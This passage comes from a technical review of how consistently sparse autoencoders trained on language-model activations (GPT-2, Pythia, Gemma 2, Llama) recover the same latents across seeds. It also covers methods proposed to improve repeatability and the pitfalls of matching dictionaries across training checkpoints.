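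Their embedding models fit this prediction. In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, recovery at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. But agreement across seeds on the same models fell sharply between 4,096 and 32,768 latents, whereas it should have risen with width if ties between groupings were the main source of disagreement. Short training could explain part of the fall, but the trend counts against hierarchy as the main cause. Paulo and Belrose's evidence that absorption plays little part also counts against this explanation.

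### Concepts without preferred axes

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a loop and colours on a curved surface. When they moved an activation gradually from one day toward the next, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of latents can serve as axes for the space that contains the shape, with the same latents active everywhere on it, or each latent can cover one region of the shape. Many choices of axes or regions are equally good, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why dictionaries differ between seeds.

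The simplest case is a plane in which the concept is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose that each SAE covers the plane with three latents, 120 degrees apart, and that the seed rotates all three by a random angle. Measured from one dictionary, the nearest latent in the other is between 0 and 60 degrees away, with every angle equally likely. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so the latents match with probability

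45.6 / 60 ≈ 0.76.

The three latents rotate together, so either all of them match or none does. The mean cosine between nearest latents is 0.83. But none of the axes is real, because any rotation of them would describe the plane equally well.

A threshold of 0.7 can therefore count many latents as matches even when the axes are arbitrary. In spaces with more dimensions, it can instead find very few matches. If we cover r dimensions with r + 1 evenly spread latents and rotate them at random, the chance of a match falls to 60% in three dimensions, 9% in ten and about 5% in twelve. Arbitrary axes could thus produce latents that almost never reappear, but only if the space has a dozen or more dimensions or too few latents to cover it.

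Bhalla and colleagues tested how real SAEs represent these shapes, using five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the best latents for reconstructing each shape and counted how many were needed. Accuracy kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the SAEs had not found compact sets of axes. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The SAEs spread each shape over many overlapping latents, which the researchers call dilution.

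The SAE's design also affects how it divides a shape. TopK SAEs split the space around the days of the week by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty split it along straight boundaries. *Projecting Assumptions* argues more generally that each SAE design assumes a certain structure in the model's concepts and can miss concepts that lack it.

These experiments show that real SAEs break up continuous concepts, which makes arbitrary choices possible, but not that those choices vary with the seed. Bhalla and colleagues use the idea to explain earlier findings about seeds, so direct evidence has to come from comparing runs.

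### Unstable latents share a region

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such evidence in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. If unstable latents are arbitrary axes for a shared space, they should differ between seeds but span the same space.

They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies. Their measure, effective rank, is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is high when the vectors spread evenly over many dimensions and low when a few dimensions dominate. With groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions. For latents that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, it was about 450.

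They then checked whether the region was the same in every run. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its picks that are correct, was about 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would score around 0.2, because few latents are unstable. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one SAE also captured the unstable latents of other SAEs well.

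Unstable latents tend to lie in the same subspace of activation space in every run, which random noise would not produce. But this subspace is large, with 450 to 500 dimensions, or around 60% of the total. Even a randomly chosen subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical random vector.

There is another explanation for the shared region. Many unstable latents respond to spelling, and a model may represent a very large number of spelling patterns in one part of activation space, each with its own real direction. If the SAE has enough latents for only some of these patterns, different seeds would learn different ones from the same region. The learned directions would then vary between seeds without being arbitrary, because each would match a pattern the model represents.

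Song and colleagues showed with synthetic data that a shortage of latents can have this effect. When they trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 true directions, the latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.75 with the true directions and 0.60 between seeds. When some groups of directions occurred more often than others, the common groups got more than their share of latents. By the fitted formula, a group ten times as frequent would get about 22 times as many. Rare patterns such as word beginnings would be the most likely to have no latent.

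Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation on synthetic data with 32 dimensions. They made each activation by adding eight directions from a set of 80 spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out directions in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, but as a group they covered similar dimensions in different runs, with overlap well above chance.

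This shows that crowding real directions into a small space can make them unrepeatable, even when the rest of the dictionary is stable. But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the mismatches, because three evenly spaced latents would match 76% of the time, and more latents spread around the plane would match more often. A rate of 25% implies that the SAEs placed very few latents in the plane, or that many of the latents mixed directions in the plane with directions outside it.

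The synthetic data do contain 20 true directions in the plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of them. They took activations on which a single unstable latent fired, added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true directions than the original latents were. The method relied on knowing how many directions to look for, and using the recovered directions did not improve the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises in the same way.

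### Latents in crowded regions reappear more often

The rotation account seems to imply that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary are the least repeatable, since they have the most alternatives nearby. Lim and colleagues expected this too. They measured crowding as the mean cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, and compared it with whether the latent reappeared in other runs.

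They found instead that crowded latents were more likely to reappear in SAEs for Pythia-70M with k = 64. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Firing frequency scored 0.61, and a classifier using all six of their statistics scored 0.87. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2, with a lower score of 0.70.

Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder vectors, which might by itself create some link between them. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the second dictionary, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no latent passed the 0.7 threshold. When they instead labelled the closest pairs as stable, in the same proportion as before, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance.

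Crowded latents might also pass the threshold by matching a nearby direction instead of a true counterpart. That would fit the rotation account, because a well-covered region always has some direction close by. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired. The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent in the other SAE. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the least crowded.

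These controls make it unlikely that most stable latents are arbitrary axes that happened to land close together. They are weaker evidence about unstable latents, because the activation check covered only stable ones. An unstable latent can have few close neighbours and still belong to a shared space of several hundred dimensions, where even a thousand latents would be sparsely spread. The rotation account therefore remains possible for unstable latents in large spaces, but not as a general rule that crowding causes instability.

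Lim and colleagues suggest that regions crowded with latents represent important concepts, for which every run learns several latents, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the initialization. A shortage of latents would produce a similar pattern, since common groups of concepts would get many latents and rare groups would get few.

### Is there a canonical set of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing SAEs of different widths. If many dictionaries are about equally good because concepts can be grouped in many ways, more training will not single out a correct one. Researchers would then choose a dictionary because it is useful, and its latents would not be evidence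 that the model groups concepts the same way.

Peng and colleagues reply that a true list of concepts can exist even if SAEs disagree, because each SAE recovers only part of it. Their recovery principle explains why width and training data affect which part an SAE recovers. It explains disagreement between seeds less well, since two runs on the same data should find the same frequent concepts. But the principle guarantees recovery only for those concepts, so the runs could still use their remaining latents differently.

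Song and colleagues cite their mean cosine of about 0.8 as evidence that better designs and training choices can largely solve inconsistency. That average doesn't prove that the shared directions are real, because three randomly rotated latents in a plane have a mean cosine of 0.83. If training were the main problem, improving it should raise both reconstruction quality and agreement. Longer training does this up to a point, but the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 levels off near 8%. The five-step encoder improved reconstruction but made agreement worse.

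If some concepts have no preferred axes, a better dictionary or training method would still not produce a single set of latents for them. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different latents and both be correct, just as two maps can use different grids for the same city. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues instead that two SAEs that find different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct. For concepts without preferred axes, the repeatable finding would be the plane, and losing one latent would not matter as long as other latents still covered the plane.

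Each position may be right about different latents. About half of the latents in GPT-2 appear in nearly every run, and Lim and colleagues' results suggest that such latents respond to the same inputs each time. It is unclear whether the unstable ones are arbitrary axes or real directions that most runs miss, but interventions on the model could help answer this. If the model's output changes just as smoothly between two unstable latents as along either one, as it did between days of the week, then the axes are probably arbitrary. If only certain directions have a distinct effect, the model has concepts in those directions that a larger or better-trained SAE might find.

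## Methods that make dictionaries more repeatable, and what repeatability proves

If two laboratories train SAEs on the same model and get different latents, neither can rely on the other's labels, and an explanation built from one dictionary may have no equivalent in the other. Song and colleagues therefore argue that designers should treat consistency as a main goal rather than check for it afterwards. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls it a "bare minimum" for some uses, such as overseeing a model or steering it (adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour). Several groups have designed SAEs for consistency, and most of their methods raise agreement between runs, but higher agreement isn't always evidence that the latents are closer to what the model represents.

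### Constraining a single run

Ordinary training doesn't force a latent's encoder vector eᵢ to correspond to its decoder vector dᵢ. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measured the inner product eᵢ · dᵢ in public SAEs for three language models and found two groups of latents, one with values near 1 and the other near 0. In an SAE for a Pythia model, the inner product correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a larger SAE.

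Aligned training fixes the inner product at 1 for every latent. It trains a free vector aᵢ and computes the encoder vector from it:

eᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢ (1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖².

If dᵢ = (1, 0) and aᵢ = (0.3, 0.5), then eᵢ = (1, 0.5). If we ignore the encoder's bias, an activation equal to dᵢ makes the latent fire at strength 1, so the decoder returns exactly dᵢ. Training can still change the second entry of eᵢ, which helps correct for the latent's overlap with other latents.

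Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 4,096 to 65,536 latents. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were dead. Aligned training eliminated almost all of these dead latents and improved reconstruction. In the stability test, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, aligned SAEs from different seeds agreed more closely than standard ones throughout training. Dead latents lower the average agreement, so part of this gain may come from having fewer of them.

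Jedryszek and Crook used a simpler method, a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They held the decoder vectors at length one, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the percentage of live latents that passed the strict encoder and decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents live at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose far less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

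The comparison also had a weak baseline. Without the penalty, the mean cosine between nearest neighbours was at most 0.32, not far above the 0.18 or so expected from random directions. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable in SAEs for the same model, though their SAEs were half as wide and their rule for counting a latent as stable was looser. The penalty might therefore help much less in SAEs that already agree well. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly chooses a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features.

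They also tested whether the surviving latents were better for steering. Adding a latent's decoder vector changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. They steered only with latents that had a valid description, which excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE and none from the unpenalized one. Counting the excluded latents as failures would lower the penalized SAE's success rate to 8.0%.

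Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, introduce Ordered SAEs, which give the latents a fixed order. The method builds on Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, so that a small set of latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Ordered SAEs extend this nesting to every active latent. Training randomly cuts off the end of the code and uses only the latents before the cut. Early latents are kept most often, so training favours putting the most useful features there. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a special case, this recovers the features in order, and they report better consistency on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M.

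Fixing the order of the latents can't by itself improve a matched score, since matching already ignores order. It helps only if the ordering requirement also changes which features the SAE learns. For instance, if a concept varies more in one direction of a plane than in another, training favors the direction with more variation for the first latent. If the concept varies equally in all directions, every direction is equally good for the first latent, so the result still depends on the seed.

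The evidence on nested designs is mixed. HierarchicalTopK had fewer unstable latents than TopK on GPT-2. But *Beyond SAEs* compared seven designs on CLIP, and the Matryoshka SAE had the lowest mean decoder cosine, 0.27, compared with 0.56 for TopK.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes two changes to the TopK SAE. It lets latents take negative values, so one latent can cover a direction and its opposite, and it penalizes overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. The penalty on a set S of such latents is

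R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ),

which is zero when all their decoder vectors are perpendicular. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 would give R = 0.25. The paper calls the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE.

Allowing negative values accounts for most of the gain on language-model activations. On Pythia-160M, this change alone raised the mean decoder cosine between seeds from 0.81 to 0.87 and the number of active latents that two SAEs shared on a typical token from about 23 to 31 out of 40. Adding the overlap penalty lowered these figures to 0.86 and 28. In DINOv2, the penalty made the active latents more consistent but slightly lowered the decoder cosine. Both changes made reconstruction a little worse in both models. The error on Pythia rose from 0.166 for TopK to 0.179 for the full iSAE.

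Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that unstable latents lie in directions where activations vary little, so errors there add little to the usual squared error. They changed the reconstruction loss to give those errors more weight, which reduced instability but also substantially lowered explained variance.

### Solving for each code

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the method that *Beyond SAEs* introduces, has no trained encoder. It instead searches for a good code for each activation, using the current dictionary:

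z = the non-negative code that minimizes ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The search runs for 30 steps. The penalty makes the active latents too weak, so a second, shorter search without the penalty adjusts their strengths. ConSDL then holds the codes fixed, updates the dictionary to improve the reconstruction, and repeats the process on the next batch. Another penalty pushes apart decoder vectors that are active on the same input and point in similar directions.

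The paper argues that a poor code gives the dictionary a poor training signal. It supports this with TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data with 3,072 known directions. Their decoder vectors closely matched the true directions, with a mean cosine of 0.98, but their activations had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true strengths. Searching for better codes with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.95. With 9,216 true directions, the TopK dictionary was so poor that better codes didn't help.

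The researchers compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using three widths and three sparsity levels. ConSDL's mean decoder cosine between seeds was 0.84, and the mean correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of the other six designs, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of them on each measure. Compared with its strongest competitors, ConSDL therefore mainly makes latents fire more consistently between seeds, and improves the agreement of their decoder directions only slightly.

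This improvement requires much more computing time. On Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents, ConSDL took about ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE and 22 times as long to run once trained. Its reconstruction quality was similar to that of the other designs, and it did about as well on tests of whether one or five latents could identify a known category, such as a class of images.

ConSDL's higher agreement seems to conflict with *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where the five-step encoder lowered agreement on Pythia-160M. Several differences between the methods could explain this. The five-step encoder has an extra trained matrix, which can vary between runs, while ConSDL has no encoder to train. ConSDL also uses an L1 penalty and doesn't allow negative values, and SAEs with an L1 penalty tend to agree better across seeds. Training ConSDL with a fixed number of active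 latents instead of the L1 penalty would show how much the search itself contributes to agreement.

An experiment that removed parts of ConSDL reveals a problem with using average agreement as a goal. The dictionaries had 12,288 latents with roughly 110 to 130 active at a time:

| Version | CLIP: mean cosine | CLIP: near-duplicates | Pythia-160M: mean cosine | Pythia-160M: near-duplicates | Pythia-160M: dead |
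|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code search only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With strength adjustment | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
| Full ConSDL | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On CLIP, the two versions with the highest agreement filled much of the dictionary with near-copies. If every run finds the same direction and makes 20 copies of it, one-to-one matching counts 20 good pairs, although the runs agree on only one feature. Removing duplicates lowered agreement for the version without the similarity penalty, but agreement stayed high for full ConSDL. A study that reports higher agreement should therefore also report how many distinct, live latents the dictionary contains.

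### Combining several runs

Another approach is to accept that runs differ and combine them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) use two standard machine learning techniques. Bagging joins the latents of independently trained SAEs into one larger dictionary, while boosting trains each new SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct.

A dictionary combined from several runs is more likely to include a feature that each run finds only sometimes. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in one SAE, the probability that at least one of eight independent SAEs contains it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But the combined dictionary is eight times as wide, and its most stable features appear eight times.

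Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this in their SAE of recurring latents by removing duplicates. They pool latents from all the source SAEs, adding each one only if its decoder cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears in the source SAEs, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappear most often, and train it on about 2 million more tokens. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to fill the new dictionary mostly with stable latents.

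The new SAE reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Its score for how well descriptions of latents predict when they fire rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and its score for identifying a category from a single latent rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Its scores on two tests of removing specific information by switching off latents fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. An SAE built from the least repeatable latents reconstructed worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same short time.

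These results suggest that researchers who can train several SAEs can get more repeatable latents with little loss in reconstruction. But the scores measure how often each latent appears in ordinary SAEs. To test whether the whole procedure is repeatable, researchers would need to build two pools from separate groups of runs and compare the final dictionaries.

*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) proposed mutual feature regularization, which pushes SAEs to learn similar features during training. As Brzozowski and Chung describe it, the method trains two SAEs side by side with a penalty for learning different features, which doubles the training compute. Paulo and Belrose cite the reported improvement as a sign that ordinary TopK SAEs don't learn similar enough features by default.

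Agreement between two SAEs trained this way isn't independent evidence that their shared latents are real, since they were trained to match. A better test would be to train two such pairs separately and compare an SAE from one pair with an SAE from the other.

In a related method, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) train an SAE in rounds. After each round, they keep the latents that contribute most to next-token prediction and freeze their encoder directions for the next round. According to Jedryszek and Crook, 197 of about 65,000 latents persisted across rounds. Freezing the directions makes latents more likely to persist, so this count can't be compared with a reappearance rate from independent runs.

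### Archetypal SAEs and their shared start

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder vectors can point. They trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four seeds and found a mean decoder cosine of only about 0.5. Their remedy makes every decoder vector a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

The vectors cⱼ are reference points from the data. To limit their number, the method clusters the activations with the k-means algorithm and uses the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a short distance from its weighted average. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs agreed across runs about as well as older dictionary-learning methods, and that the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as standard SAEs.

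Their explanation is that tying the dictionary to the data leaves fewer directions to choose from. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, offer another explanation. In the standard code for the method, each decoder vector starts at one of the cluster centres. Every run uses the same centres in the same order, so the decoders are identical before training begins. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random decoders.

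Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (agreement between runs at the end of training) from stabilization (runs that start far apart moving closer together). Starting runs from the same initialization can produce stability without stabilization. They propose measuring the distance between runs throughout training, not only at the end, and did this for SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens. When archetypal SAEs shared an initialization, the distance between their decoders stayed at zero. With different random initializations, the mean cosine similarity between nearest neighbours rose from about 0.12 to 0.65 in archetypal SAEs and reached 0.83 in ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this test.

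They also separated the constraint from the starting point by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start:

| SAE | DINOv2: mean cosine | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: mean cosine | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

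The ordinary SAE initialized with k-means was more consistent across runs than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed its inputs more accurately. In these experiments, the shared initialization was enough to explain the archetypal SAE's advantage over a randomly initialized SAE.

The measurement may have inflated agreement too. Activations often have a large average component, which makes cluster centres point in broadly the same direction. The mean cosine between different centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2, but fell to about zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Without this correction, decoder vectors that stay near the centres look similar even if they represent different things. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardizing the data, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The results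 in the table include the correction, so the case against the archetypal constraint doesn't depend on whether the measurement inflated agreement.

The tests are narrow. The DINOv2 experiment used only images of rabbits, the Pythia experiments used one layer, and Brzozowski and Chung kept the default settings. The constraint could help elsewhere or after longer training, but two other groups also had trouble with it. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction on text, and *Beyond SAEs* left archetypal SAEs out of its comparison because they didn't give stable results in its experiments.

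Shared initialization is useful if the aim is only to let other people reproduce a dictionary. K-means initialization gave ordinary TopK SAEs high agreement between runs, with slightly worse reconstruction on Pythia and almost no loss on DINOv2. But that agreement depends on everyone using the same cluster centres. A stricter test would compute the centres separately for each run, from different samples of the data.

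The k-means runs also provide some of the missing evidence about data order. Their decoders started out identical, so any differences between the runs must come from batch order or other random choices, such as the initial encoder weights. These runs agreed with each other much more than randomly started ones did, especially on DINOv2, which suggests that the decoder's starting point matters more than those other choices, at least when k-means sets it.

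### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

A shared initialization can also affect comparisons between different layers. Paulo and Belrose questioned Balagansky and colleagues' 2024 study of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2 because it relied on the Gemma Scope SAEs, which used a single seed. Good matches would normally suggest that the model carries the same features from one layer to the next, but they could also result from the shared initialization.

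Neighbouring layers often have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If latent 500 starts with the same direction in the SAEs for two neighbouring layers, training on similar activations may move it toward the same feature in both. With different starting directions, the two SAEs might have learned different features from the same activations. The matched latents could still correctly describe something in both layers, but the match rate would overstate how reliably SAEs with different starting directions find it.

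Some of the similarity between layers is probably real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most GPT-2 latents with a match in the next layer were stable, and stable latents can recur without a shared seed.

Comparing the indices of matched latents is a quick check for the effect of the seed. If matched latents in the public SAEs have the same index far more often than chance allows, the shared initialization influenced which latents matched. Measuring the size of the effect would require retraining one layer's SAE with a new seed and matching its latents again.

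### Shared errors and rare concepts

Independently initialized runs still share a training objective, a dictionary width and usually a collection of text, so any bias these introduce can appear in every run. If absorption gave every SAE the same "starts with L" latent that doesn't fire on "lion", that latent would be perfectly repeatable even though it misses a word that starts with L.

Different runs can also miss the same features. If the Pile-based SAE that lacked a good latent for refusal were retrained with new seeds, the new SAEs would probably lack one too, and the repeated absence would look like evidence that the model doesn't represent refusal.

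When a latent reappears across independently initialized runs, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the seed, but weaker evidence that it stands for a concept in the model. Controls can rule out some other explanations. For example, stability collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2, so the text alone is unlikely to produce most stable latents. Changing the width or the training text tests for other biases the runs share, and intervening on the model tests whether it uses the latent's direction.

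A model can also represent a concept that rarely reappears across seeds, as when an SAE has too few latents to cover every rare spelling pattern. If a model represents 1,000 such patterns and the seed determines which 50 get a latent, each will appear in only about 5% of SAEs. Discarding unstable latents would remove all of these patterns.

Training many SAEs could distinguish this case from one in which the latents are arbitrary axes. If there were 1,000 real patterns, 96 SAEs would together find more than 99% of them and further runs would add almost nothing new, whereas with arbitrary axes in a space of several hundred dimensions, new runs would keep producing new directions. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to nine SAEs that levelled off above zero, which is slight evidence for arbitrary axes, but Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs would allow a much better test.

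How much agreement between runs matters depends on the task. A researcher who wants a short list of reproducible features can reasonably keep only stable latents. When the goal is to find a rare but dangerous behaviour, it makes more sense to collect candidates from many runs, including unstable latents, and test each one on the model, because an SAE may find the relevant direction only occasionally.

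### Checking against known answers

The true concepts are known in synthetic data but not in real models, so researchers can use synthetic data to measure whether SAEs that learn similar features also recover the true concepts.

*Beyond SAEs* compares agreement across seeds with recovery of the true dictionary and codes in 16 settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 true directions in 768 dimensions and about 60 active at a time. In some settings all directions are equally common, while in others a few are much more common than the rest. Across all methods and settings, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the codes. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in every setting.

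These correlations support using agreement to compare methods when the truth is unknown. They are less useful for judging a single latent, because much of the correlation comes from differences between easy and hard settings. For example, when all directions were equally common, TopK SAEs had a mean cosine of 0.98 with the truth for 3,072 directions and 0.23 for 9,216. SAEs that recover the truth must agree with each other, and those that fail in different ways usually won't. Song and colleagues' result with spare latents shows that agreement and recovery of the truth can still differ.

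Success on synthetic data also doesn't guarantee success on a real model. The five-step encoder reached near-perfect agreement on synthetic data but not on Pythia-160M. ConSDL's recovery was near-perfect on synthetic data, but on real activations its average cosine between seeds was 0.84. Both studies built their synthetic activations by summing a few separate directions, as these methods assume. Real activations may include curved concepts, concepts that nearly always occur together, or far more directions than the dictionary can hold.

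Synthetic data is more useful for exposing false agreement. If archetypal SAEs with a shared start agreed closely on data with known directions but recovered few of those directions, the agreement would have to come from the method. The same test could show whether a weight penalty keeps the true directions or just the most common ones, and whether a pool of recurring latents leaves out rare but real directions. The test data would need to include difficult cases, such as rare concepts and groups of directions confined to a small space, to be informative about language models.

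## Comparing checkpoints with separately trained dictionaries

A common way to follow a model through training is to run the same text through every checkpoint, train a new SAE on each set of activations, and match the latents of each dictionary with those of the next. A latent with no match in the earlier dictionary counts as born, and one with no match in the later dictionary counts as dead. Researchers treat a chain of matches across several checkpoints, called a lineage, as the history of one feature.

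Both the dictionary and the model change between checkpoints in this procedure, so some features appear or disappear only because the dictionary changed. *Learning to Read Out* calls matching features across separate dictionaries error-prone for this reason, and fits one dictionary to all checkpoints instead.

### Correcting for reruns on one checkpoint

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for one checkpoint of Pythia-160M share 42% of their latents, so 58% lack a match even though the model is the same. Suppose that an SAE for this checkpoint shares 36% of its latents with an SAE for a later checkpoint (an invented figure). Then 64% lack a match, or about 21,000 out of 32,768, but this doesn't mean that 64% of the model's features changed between the checkpoints.

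A simple correction divides one rate by the other. Let r be the match rate between reruns on one checkpoint, m the match rate between checkpoints, and s the share of features that persist in the model. If persisting features find a match at rate r and changed features never do, then

m = s × r, so s = m / r = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

By this estimate, about 14% of the features, or 4,700 latents, changed, but the correction doesn't show which ones. Unmatched latents make up 64% of the dictionary, so only about 22% of the unmatched latents would reflect a change in the model.

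The estimate assumes that an unchanged feature is as easy to find in the later checkpoint as in the earlier one. If two SAEs for the later checkpoint shared only 36% of their latents with each other, the overlap could fall from 42% to 36% even if no features had changed. A careful study would therefore measure r at both checkpoints, with the same width, sparsity and training length as in the main comparison. Accidental matches matter less, since the estimate would rise only from 14% to 16% if 5% of changed features were matched by accident.

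Starting weights can also distort the result. If every checkpoint's SAE starts from the same seed, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did, the shared starting weights may raise the match rate between checkpoints. Reruns with different seeds don't share starting weights, so dividing by their match rate would then understate the change.

The least plausible assumption is that the changed features were as repeatable as the others. Suppose 40% of latents have a match in 95% of reruns and the other 60% in about 7%, which also averages 42%. If only repeatable features changed, a change in 6% of all features would lower the match rate to 36%. If all the unrepeatable features changed, the rate would fall by only four points, and another 2% of features, all repeatable, would have to change for it to reach 36%. The two match rates are therefore compatible with a change in anywhere from 6% to 62% of the features.

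### A same-model baseline in practice

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured a baseline of this kind when comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each Pythia latent, they recorded the highest correlation between its activations and those of any Mamba latent, and these values averaged 0.74.

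SAEs for Pythia and Mamba had an average correlation of 0.74, but a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model averaged only 0.81. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore appears even when the model stays the same. SAEs for a Pythia model trained from another seed averaged 0.76, so switching to Mamba lowers the average by only 0.02 more than retraining Pythia does. The true difference may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidates for the best match.

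Matching by correlation also favours simple features. Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs and found that those with a correlation near 1 mostly fired on individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs that responded to a more complex theme usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Researchers who accept only matches above some correlation will therefore fail to match complex features more often, even if the model keeps them.

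### Apparent deaths in an unchanged model

Missed matches accumulate when a lineage has to survive several comparisons. Imagine that a researcher trains six SAEs on one checkpoint of GPT-2 and treats them as six successive checkpoints, which gives five comparisons. If every latent had the 75% average chance of a match that Gerasimov and colleagues measured, the share of lineages that survived would be

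0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

Even if the model never changed, three quarters of the features would seem to disappear over successive comparisons. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, each comparison would show about 4,100 features disappearing and as many new ones appearing.

Latents differ widely in how often they reappear, so the survivors would not be a random sample. About 52% of the GPT-2 latents reappear in at least 95% of runs. At a rate of exactly 0.95, this group alone would leave

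0.52 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.40

of the dictionary alive after five comparisons, and the other latents would add only a few percentage points. Half of the dictionary would supply about nine tenths of the survivors. On average, these survivors would fire more often than other latents and contribute more to the reconstruction, because stable latents do. A researcher could easily conclude that a model keeps its most important features throughout training, when the procedure had merely selected the most repeatable latents.

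Comparing the first and last dictionaries directly provides a check on a chain of comparisons. In the unchanged model, 75% of latents would match in the direct comparison, however many SAEs came in between. If the chain loses many more latents than the direct comparison, missed matches along the way are a likely cause.

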